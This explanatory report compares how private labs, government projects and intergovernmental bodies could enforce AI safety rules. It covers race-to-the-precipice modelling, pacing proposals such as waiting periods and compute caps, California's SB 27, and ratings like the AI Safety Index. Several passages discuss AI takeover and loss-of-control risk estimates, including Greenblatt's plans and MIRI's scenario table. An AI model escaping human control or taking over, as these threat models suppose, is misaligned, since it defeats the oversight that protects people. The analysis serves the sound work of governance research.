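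The IAEA's record is mixed. Its inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites in the 1980s but missed a secret weapons programme, which was discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. Governments then wrote an agreement giving inspectors wider access, though each country can choose whether to accept it. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear bomb four years later. The agency can report a violation to the UN Security Council, but any of the five permanent members can veto a response.

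Inspectors could easily find the largest data centres, which use as much electricity as a city. It would be much harder to find out what the chips inside were doing, and better methods would gradually let developers build dangerous models with fewer chips. The inspectorate could use the import limits in the Future of Life Institute's plan as a penalty without relying on the Security Council, as long as the few countries that make advanced chips and chipmaking machines cooperated. The limits would have little effect on a country that had already imported enough chips or could make its own.

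Members would need inspectors to enforce a ban on rival developers, because they would have to check that nobody was training a large model in secret. An inspectorate does not need a joint laboratory, so if governments can agree on only one of the two, the inspectorate looks like the better place to start.

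## How does racing weaken enforcement?

A developer that stops work to fix a safety problem loses time. The delay matters little if no rival is close, but a lab with a rival only a few weeks behind may lose its lead, and anyone with the power to stop the work knows this.

The rivals differ by arrangement. Private labs race each other. A government-run project could end that race inside one country, but it would then compete with other governments. Members of an industry consortium compete with companies that never joined, and normally with each other as well. An intergovernmental project competes with the countries outside it. This matters for enforcement because one government can, at least in principle, hold every lab in its territory to the same rule, but nobody has that authority over both the United States and China.

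Racing can also make fines too small to deter violations. Suppose, using invented figures, that leading the market is worth $100 billion to a lab and that skipping a safety test raises its chance of leading by two percentage points. The expected gain from skipping the test is $2 billion. The maximum EU fine for a lab with a turnover of $50 billion is $1.5 billion, so skipping the test would pay even if the Commission were certain to find out.

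### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, a technical report that became a journal article in 2016, reduced the problem to a few variables:

- There are *n* teams. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ.
- Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first AI.
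- The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions make no difference.
- A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely. The letter *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

A large µ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, that point is

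*s* = µ / (*e* × *n*)

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1.

Two completely hostile teams, with µ = 1, both start at a safety level of 0.9. If one cuts its level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.9 to it and losing is worth nothing, so the cut gains it 0.009. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now one percentage point more likely to end in disaster, which loses it 0.005. Both teams therefore keep cutting until they reach 0.5, where another small cut would gain and lose the same amount. The risk of disaster is now 50%, and each team still wins half the time, just as it would if both had taken every precaution.

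The table gives the risk of disaster in other cases, worked out from the same paper's formulas with µ = 1.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

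More teams usually mean more danger, because a team with four rivals would probably have lost anyway and so gives up less by skimping on safety. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. With µ = 5 and half-hostile teams, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to about 1%, because only weak teams skimp on safety and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

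Less hostility always helps. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technology or merging projects to reduce it.

Information about where teams stand can make them less careful. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to catch up, and a leader that can see a close rival cuts its precautions to stay ahead. When everyone knows everything, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by *e*, the rival's hostility, which is 1 for a completely hostile rival. A leader that is 0.3 ahead of such a rival therefore chooses a safety level of 0.3, and would choose 0.6 if the rival were half as hostile.

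That complicates enforcement, which depends on finding out what labs are doing. Anthropic's competitors, for example, could read METR's published estimate of how fast the company was improving its models. The model does not support secrecy in every case, though. Labs presumably have some idea of their own capability, and in the table, half-hostile teams that already know their own capability become safer when they also learn the other teams' capabilities. An inspector could also report sensitive findings to a regulator without showing them to rivals.

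### Adding an enforcer

Armstrong and colleagues' model of the race includes nobody who could inspect a team, punish it or make it keep an agreement. The race happens only once, so nobody can learn from a near miss. The model also assumes that every precaution puts a team at a disadvantage, although in reality customers may prefer an AI that reliably follows instructions. Because of these simplifications, the percentages are not forecasts.

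A crude model of enforcement adds a regulator to the example of two hostile teams that don't know either team's capability. If the regulator holds both teams to a safety level of 0.9, the risk falls from 50% to 10%, and each team still wins half the time.

If the rule binds only one team, the other team's best choice is a safety level of about 0.75, because it no longer has to cut safety as far to get ahead. The unbound team wins 64% of the time, and the risk of disaster is about 20%. So one careful team can make the race considerably safer, even though it usually loses.

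The careful team also benefits, with its expected payoff rising from 0.25 to 0.33 because disasters are rarer. But once its rival has settled at 0.75, the careful team could get 0.39 by secretly dropping to about 0.65. The rival can work this out, so it has little reason to believe a promise that nobody can check. This may be the best case for enforcement from a lab's point of view, since a lab that wants its rivals to relax needs someone who can enforce its promises.

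### One project or several?

If extra teams make a race more dangerous, merging them could reduce the danger. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar found it very unclear whether a merger would be good or bad, but tentatively guessed that it would be bad.

A single project would reduce racing between Western companies, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside it might still compete, and regulation could slow separate companies down. Competition also has some good effects, since rivals examine each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer products if customers can tell the difference.

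Pooling American computing power could lengthen or shorten the US lead over China. A longer lead would leave more time to stop for safety work. But China might pool its own resources in response or try to slow the American project by blockading Taiwan, and a large bureaucracy might innovate less. Even with a longer lead, the government would find it politically harder to pause at the crucial moment if it had justified the merger as a way to beat China.

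Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a rough idea of how much this could matter. Suppose four American labs and one Chinese lab are all half-hostile to one another, and everyone knows everyone's capability. The risk is 67%. If the American labs merge, leaving two teams, the risk falls to 42%. But if the merger also makes the two sides completely hostile, the risk returns to 67%.

Theft is just as hard to predict. A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and more help from the government, but it would also be a more valuable target, so it might face earlier and more serious attacks. Davidson and Hadshar think a merger would protect models better against weaker thieves than against China, which has the resources and the motive to keep trying.

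Davidson and Hadshar worry most about concentration of power. A single project would have no competitor with the expertise to expose its malpractice. It would have less reason to sell its best models to others, and it would be closer to the government, since there is only one president to deal with. Its designers could add checks and balances, but Davidson and Hadshar point out that these would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and so easier to abandon. Losing informed rivals would weaken enforcement, because they are among the few outsiders who can recognise a bad safety test.

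Davidson and Hadshar list several objections to their own view. Good security might be possible for one project but not for several. China might be unable to speed up much. AI escaping human control, or terrorists obtaining a dangerous model, might be a greater danger than concentrated power. (They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI at under 10%, lower than many others do.) Regulation might also fail to restrain competing companies. This last objection looks stronger than it did in 2024, because Congress has still passed no comprehensive law and the White House Accord is nonbinding.

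Another suggestion is to keep several projects but require a central body's approval before any of them trains a much more capable model. This would keep the informed rivals and put all the domestic projects under one enforcer, but it would not change the race with China.

### Can the United States afford to slow down?

Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States has a large enough advantage over China to pace frontier AI development. The United States has about nine times as much AI computing power, and this advantage becomes more valuable as AI improves, because the same chips can run more AI researchers and workers. Parrack considers it more important than a few months' lead in research. The paper considers three ways the argument could fail: China might pool its computers while American companies keep theirs separate, export controls might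 break down, or the United States might misjudge its lead and fall behind.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American labs would slow Chinese ones too. Chinese companies train on American models' answers and sometimes steal methods, so they would have less to copy. This seems right for a short delay, but over several years Chinese labs could do more of the work themselves, and no American regulator could stop them.

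The main disagreement is therefore over how long a delay has to last. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small and rejects a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress. The American lead is much shorter than that, so on his view the United States would probably need an agreement with China.

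### The calls for a slower pace

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automating AI research could make AI improve faster than people can understand or control it, and that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

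Frontier lab employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, OpenAI endorsed the idea and said that the world might at some point need to pace AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs to two players who would both do better by cooperating but each have a reason to cheat. Sam Altman said that the attack on Hugging Face had made OpenAI pause its own training, so a lab can evidently stop alone when it is alarmed enough.

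Amodei's September essay, which the heads of rival labs supported, called for embedded evaluators, which a company can admit without falling behind. It also called for two steps that depend on governments. Democratic governments and industry would govern the pace of development together, and the United States would seek an agreement with China while keeping its export controls.

Anthropic has since slowed one part of its work without waiting for them. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security of its model weights and the model's alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him saying that no incident prompted the delay and that six weeks is "very substantial" in a race where leading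 American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that make models more capable to projects such as alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

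The delay may do little to slow dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it will postpone them by a median of only two to three days, about a twentieth of the delay's length. The estimate uses the AI Futures Project's model of how AI speeds up AI research. The project modelled a pause in pretraining while Anthropic's other research and development continued, so the company would still be finding better methods to use in January. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the delay's effect.

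This estimate comes from one group's model and covers only the delay to capabilities. Six weeks of work by 100 extra people could still make the next model safer or harder to steal. But outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the delay is real. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. METR's staff at Anthropic may be better able to check, if their access covers the training schedule.

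Amodei also promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Lifland expects this to matter more than the six-week delay if Anthropic keeps it up, because it applies to every new generation. It would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and neither waiting period comes close to that.

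Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic's offer to slowing a car from 90 km/h to 85 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. The comparison is fair as a judgement of the speed, but 14 days could still be a useful trial of a rule that might later apply to everyone, because Anthropic will find out which uses of a new model are hard to classify.

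### From a call to a rule

An inspector enforcing pacing would need something to measure, but Leicht (2026) argues in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what pacing means in practice. He warns that policymakers will adopt a flawed version unless someone works out the enforcement now.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a fairly precise waiting period. A lab sends an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint that identifies a model's exact weights. The lab may then use that version only for safety testing until a fixed number of days has passed, starting at 10 and perhaps rising to 90. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early. The hash proves when the waiting period started and which model it covers, but the auditor would also need the lab's usage records to check that nobody used the model for anything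 else in the meantime.

Another approach is to limit the computing power a lab uses to make its models more capable. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that labs disclose how they use their chips and that an independent auditor check the figures. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI progress by a year, far longer than the waiting periods would. But a cap this restrictive also gives labs a strong reason to cheat, for example by labelling capability research as safety research. Larsen and Dean concede on their website that basic auditing would be unreliable under those conditions, though they think extra measures could keep the error to about 6%.

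Pachocki has suggested common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Developers would agree not to train models that score better than the limit until they can monitor AI well enough. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a lab could game this limit. For example, a model that never learned to use the letter Z would predict ordinary text worse but could still be extremely capable.

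A California bill introduced on 8 December, SB 27, would write two of these ideas into law from April 2027. It would cap the share of computing power that the largest developers spend on frontier research, and make them wait before using a new model for that research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, but they find serious gaps:

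- The bill does not yet say how high the cap is or how long the wait lasts.
- Labs could escape both rules by doing their research with models trained on fewer than 10^25 calculations.
- Independent checks of the computing figures would begin only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap, and until then the regulator would have no power to audit them.

The bill's penalties are much stronger than those in SB 53. A court could order a lab to comply and fine it for each violation and each day. Each daily fine could be up to $1 million or a share of the lab's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The bill leaves that share blank. Because the total fine grows daily, a lab would gain less by delaying compliance. But for the first 18 months the state would depend on the labs' own figures, so it might never find a violation to fine.

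Oscar reports in *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI* that a panel of Swift Centre forecasters gave a 19% chance that deliberate pacing, voluntary or compulsory, will delay AI capable of doing nearly all white-collar work by a year or more.

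## How have the three arrangements been rated?

Researchers have rated ways of organising AI development with tables of pros and cons, percentages, votes and letter grades. Most of these ratings compare how likely each arrangement is to end in catastrophe, or how responsibly each private lab behaves. None of the ratings described here scores private labs, government-run projects and consortia on how well each would enforce a safety rule.

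### Comparing arrangements

In the Forethought note that contains the draft treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI", William MacAskill first considers whether an international project is a good idea, comparing it with a US-only government project, regulated private companies and a project led by the United Nations. An international project would limit any one country's power better than a US-only project and would look more legitimate, but it would be more bureaucratic and might keep secrets less well. Compared with private companies, it might reduce racing but concentrate power and slow innovation. MacAskill tentatively prefers the international project and gives no scores. The table shows how uncertain such judgements are, since it lists a possible larger lead over competitors as an advantage over the US-only project and falling behind competitors as a drawback.

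Bostrom compares his own open global investment model with projects resembling the Manhattan Project, CERN and Intelsat, in remarks he calls "brief and tentative". He finds investor-owned companies quicker to set up and easier to fund than the alternatives, and more acceptable to people who already have power. He makes one calculation about fairness, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has an equal share and 1 if one person has everything. If Americans, who are about 4.2% of the world's population, shared a national project equally and everyone else got nothing, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. Bostrom estimates that the coefficient for the world's stock ownership is 0.90 to 0.92, so he concludes that an investor-owned company would spread profits and influence more evenly than a national project would.

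The estimate for influence is doubtful because his own example of such a company includes founder shares with 1,000 votes each, which could make voting power much more concentrated than stock ownership. The calculation also does not measure safety.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) uses a stricter format, rating each of four scenarios for four dangers. The report comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that expects superintelligence to end in human extinction by default. In the first scenario, governments build the ability to stop frontier AI development everywhere and eventually use it. In the other three, the US government races to build AI itself, private companies continue under light regulation, or countries slow each other down by threatening sabotage.

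| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in, such as a lasting dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

Barnett and Scher do not add up their ratings. If Low counts as 0, Mid as 1 and High as 2, the halt scores 1, the threat of sabotage scores 4, and the US project and light regulation of private companies tie at 6, where lower is better. Counting misuse twice would favor the US project, 6 to 8, while counting war twice would favor private companies, 7 to 8. The table therefore does not clearly favor either a government project or private labs, and it does not include a project that several governments run together.

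The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the estimates of Anthropic's pause, sorts the possibilities into plans. Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post on the group's blog, defines them as follows:

- Plan A: the United States, China and others agree to slow down, and can check that everyone complies.
- Plan B: the US government builds a lead of at least a year without such an agreement, then spends it on safety research.
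- Plan C: companies lead, and at least one of them is somewhat concerned about safety and tries to get far enough ahead to work on it.
- Plan D: companies race, and the leader is not concerned.

Marsh ranks Plan A well above Plan B, and Plan B above the other two. The post says catastrophe is "at least half as likely" under Plan A as under Plan B, but the argument makes sense only if this means at most half as likely. Each plan combines an arrangement with assumptions about how careful people are. Private labs could still build the models under Plan A, so its first place is not evidence against private labs. Plan D is dangerous partly because it is defined as having a careless leader.

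*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under its Plan A and 75% under its Plan E, which has almost no dedicated safety effort. Although Plan A is the safest, Greenblatt recommends concentrating on Plans C and D, where staff and leaders inside AI companies matter most.

Some published percentages that look like safety ratings are estimates of how likely a plan is to happen. In July 2026, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommended a US–China deal that would delay superintelligence until 2040. According to a summary by Timewell, the group gave Plan A a 3–15% chance of happening and Plan D a 25–50% chance. This order is nearly the reverse of the group's preferences.

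In an online discussion, one researcher informally ranked an international coalition first, a US government project second and a race between companies last. But the researcher also gave the US project a hoped-for lead of one to three years and the coalition a lead of more than ten. With that much extra time, almost any arrangement would look safer. Another participant replied that the order was not obvious, because centralising development could create new dangers.

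| Rating | Main criteria | Method | First choice | Does it score enforcement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Power, legitimacy, racing, secrecy, feasibility | Pros and cons | International project led by democracies | No |
| Bostrom | Fairness, speed, funding, secrecy, acceptability | Short discussion and one calculation | Investor-owned companies | No |
| Barnett and Scher | Loss of control, misuse, war, lock-in | Low, Mid or High, by the authors' judgement | A global halt | No, though the pros and cons mention controls |
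| Marsh | Takeover by AI or by a dictator | Argument and a rough ratio | Plan A | No, but Plan A assumes that verification works |
| Greenblatt | AI takeover | Percentage estimates | Plan A is safest | No |
| Online list | Safety of building superintelligence | One person's ranking | International coalition | No |

### What the Millennium Project's panel voted on

More people took part in *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024), a study by the Millennium Project, an international network for research on the future. The network had earlier put 22 questions to 55 AGI experts. For this second phase, its local branches recruited a broader group that included diplomats, lawyers, futurists and ethicists.

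The survey ran online from 15 November to 31 December 2023. It was a "real-time Delphi", in which people give ratings, read one another's comments and can change their answers until the deadline. A traditional Delphi survey works in separate rounds.

Accounts of the panel's size differ. A later web page, the Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*, says that 335 people assessed the proposals. According to the original report, 338 people from 65 countries signed in, but many only wanted to look, and 229 answered at least one question. (The 229 can be misread as 2,292 because a footnote mark "2" follows it. The report also says that 113 people gave no answers, but 338 minus 229 is 109.) Between 179 and 190 people rated each governance model, only a little over half of the 335 cited on the web page.

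The percentages below come from the vote counts. The report's own figures for the first two models are one point higher because they are sums of rounded numbers.

| Model | Raters | High or very high effectiveness | Low or very low |
|---|---|---|---|
| A body of governments, companies, academics and others, which uses narrow AI systems to help monitor AGI | 179 | 50% | 20% |
| A UN agency for AGI, with some work left to other UN bodies and the World Trade Organization | 184 | 46% | 24% |
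| AGI that emerges from many developers and that nobody owns | 187 | 45% | 25% |
| The most powerful AI chips in a few internationally supervised centres | 180 | 42% | 36% |
| A UN agency with separate divisions for narrow AI and AGI | 190 | 41% | 26% |

The result is close to a five-way tie. Only nine points separate first from last in the third column, and each figure would have a margin of error of about seven points even if the raters had been a random sample. The raters were volunteers recruited by the organisers' own network, so the true uncertainty is larger. The order also depends on how the votes are counted, because the chip centres come fourth by favourable ratings but last if unfavourable ratings are subtracted.

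The panel did not compare the three arrangements or vote on whether a private lab or a national project would be easier to police. Four of the five models are international bodies or controls, and the fifth has no owner. The supervised chip centres come closest to an intergovernmental project, and they drew the most opposition. Participants pointed out that countries outside the treaty could carry on, and that the centres would attract hackers.

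Another question, which is more useful for enforcement, covered the features a UN agency should require when it certified national licensing systems. The highest-rated feature was the ability of people or software to switch off an AGI that broke its operating rules, which 70% of respondents gave 9 or 10 out of 10. An independent system to monitor compliance continually got those marks from 38%, and constant auditing by software inside the AGI from 29%. Some of the low marks may reflect doubts about the software, since one participant objected that people who ignored the law would also ignore this requirement. Still, the panel seems to have cared more about being able to stop an AGI than about detecting violations.

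### How the AI Safety Index grades companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares developers within the private arrangement. The summer edition, its fourth, covers nine companies. Evidence becomes a grade in several steps:

1. The institute's staff collect evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, such as whether a company tests for dangerous capabilities and how it protects whistleblowers. The evidence comes mostly from public documents, plus a 35-question survey of the companies.
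2. Seven outside experts read the evidence for the areas they know and give each company a letter from A+ to F in each of them. They grade against a fixed standard, not on a curve, and decide for themselves how much each indicator should count.
3. The institute turns letters into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averages the experts' grades for each area.
4. It averages the six areas to get the overall score, so each area counts for a sixth.

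The evidence runs to 3 June 2026, so the grades predate OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and the White House Accord.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
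| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The scores are more informative than the letters. The institute appears to round down, so OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 and xAI missed a passing grade by 0.05. (The report's text gives OpenAI a C+ in one place, but its table and summary give a C.) Differences this small mean little. If three experts graded one area and one of them raised OpenAI's grade by a full letter, the area's score would rise by 0.33 and the overall score by about 0.06, enough for a C+. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much the experts disagreed. The gap between the top three companies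 and the rest is much harder to attribute to differences between graders.

A company's grade doesn't show how well it enforces its rules, because it averages enforcement with many other matters, including the company's watermarks and military contracts. The experts' comments are more informative. They objected that OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, and they could not tell who at Google DeepMind can halt a release without the executives' agreement. At xAI, they found no procedure linking a breached threshold to a decision about release. They thought almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that its own staff had been using a model widely for some time before outsiders finished testing it.

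Mistral objected to its last place, telling Axios in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the Index penalises open-weight models, which customers can download and fit with their own safety controls. It also argued that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is itself dangerous. The complaint is fair about some indicators, such as the one on stopping customers from training away a model's safeguards, which is very hard for a company that releases the weights. But it does not explain why Mistral had no published safety framework, and Alibaba and Z.ai, which also release open-weight models, both scored higher. Controls that customers choose also don't protect against a customer who wants to do harm.

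Another way to grade developers is to test their models' behaviour. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports large differences in how leading models act as autonomous agents, with open-weight models doing worst. Such a tracker depends less on what companies choose to publish, but it doesn't measure whether a lab followed its own rules.

### Scoring enforcement, with two sets of weights

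The table below scores the arrangements directly on enforcement, from 1 (weak) to 5 (strong). The scores are illustrative and assume American labs under current law, a classified national project under a president, and an intergovernmental project like the one in MacAskill's draft. The table leaves out industry consortia because their members remain private labs.

| | Private lab | Government-run project | Intergovernmental project |
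|---|---|---|---|
| Detection of breaches | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Independence of whoever decides | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Power to stop | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Penalties | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **Average with equal weights** | **2.75** | **2.25** | **2.50** |
| **Average with 40% on power to stop and 20% on each of the others** | **2.40** | **2.80** | **2.60** |

Many people can expose a private lab's breach of safety standards, but American regulators have no express power to stop the lab's releases. The head of a government project can stop its releases but would also judge whether the project had met the standards. Legal immunities might protect an intergovernmental project from fines.

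With equal weights, the private lab comes first and the government project last. Raising the weight on the power to stop from 25% to 40% reverses the order. If *w* is that weight and the other criteria share the rest equally, the private lab scores 10(1 − *w*)/3 + *w* and the government project scores 4(1 − *w*)/3 + 5*w*. With these scores, both tie with the intergovernmental project when *w* is one third.

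Either weighting is defensible. Someone who worries about an irreversible release should put more weight on preventing it, while someone who expects many small breaches might care more about detection and penalties.

The definition of a criterion can matter more than its weight. The government project gets a 5 because its head could stop the work. If the criterion were whether anyone could stop the work against the president's wishes, the score might fall to 1. The private lab would then match or beat the government project on every criterion, so no choice of weights could put the government project ahead.

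Averaging also lets a high score on one criterion offset a low score on another, but enforcement can fail because of a single weakness. A strong power to stop a breach is useless if nobody finds it. If the analyst instead gives each arrangement its lowest score on any criterion, all three get a 1.

### Why the ratings are hard to trust

It is unfair to compare an ideal version of one option with the likely version of another. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of losing control under a global halt as Low, presumably assuming that the halt works, and mention separately that it would be difficult to implement. If governments attempted a halt and one of them cheated, the danger might be closer to that of a race. Barnett and Scher's table defines the US project as a race, although a government could in principle run a cautious project.

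Bostrom warns that the relevant alternatives are those with a realistic chance of being adopted. He generously assumes that all Americans would share a national project equally. But his discussion of fairness describes an "ideal-type" investor-owned company, whose shares anyone in the world with enough money could buy. A real American government might well restrict Chinese investors. It would be fairer to rate every option twice, once as designed and once as it would probably operate.

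Criteria can also overlap, so that one advantage counts several times. Bostrom lists seven advantages of his model over a Manhattan Project, but at least three depend largely on wide share ownership: elites would support the company, more people would share the benefits, and rival countries would have less reason to race. These effects may all be real, but they would all disappear if few foreigners bought shares.

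In the scoring example, adding a criterion that overlaps with an existing one can change which arrangement ranks first. Suppose an analyst who gives double weight to the power to stop adds a fifth criterion, openness to outsiders, and gives the private lab 4, the government project 1 and the intergovernmental project 2. The private lab moves from last place to first, with 2.67 against 2.50 for each of the others. Openness matters here mainly because it helps people find breaches, which the detection criterion already covers.

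Those who rate the arrangements usually prefer options they have developed or promoted themselves, as Forethought, Bostrom, Barnett and Scher, and the AI Futures Project all do. This does not make them wrong, since people tend to propose what they think is best, but it does mean that their rankings are not independent tests. The four also disagree. One favours investor-owned companies, one an international project, and the others a halt or an agreed slowdown.

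The Future of Life Institute campaigns for stronger action against AI risk. Axios noted that several of its experts share its concerns. One of them founded a group that lobbies for AI regulation. Two of the ten indicators for information sharing reward companies for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement it organised against building superintelligence, though a company could refuse both and still be safe. The institute publishes its evidence, so sceptical readers can grade the companies again themselves.

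The Index's most serious weakness for judging enforcement is that it can count disclosure as safety. The Index acknowledges that companies control what they reveal, that it has to assume their official reports are true, and that it cannot judge how well they protect model weights. The 2025 study of White House commitments had a similar problem. In the Index, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all got their best grade for information sharing. Alibaba and Z.ai did better than Meta on current harms, the area closest to how products behave in use, but Meta finished well ahead of both overall. This was partly because Meta had published a safety framework and told the institute more about its practices.

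This bias would be much worse in a comparison between arrangements. The US Navy's reactor programme has an excellent safety record but publishes little about how it achieved that record, so it might well fail on an index of this kind. A classified AI project would get a similar grade whether its safety staff could stop a dangerous training run or did not know about it.
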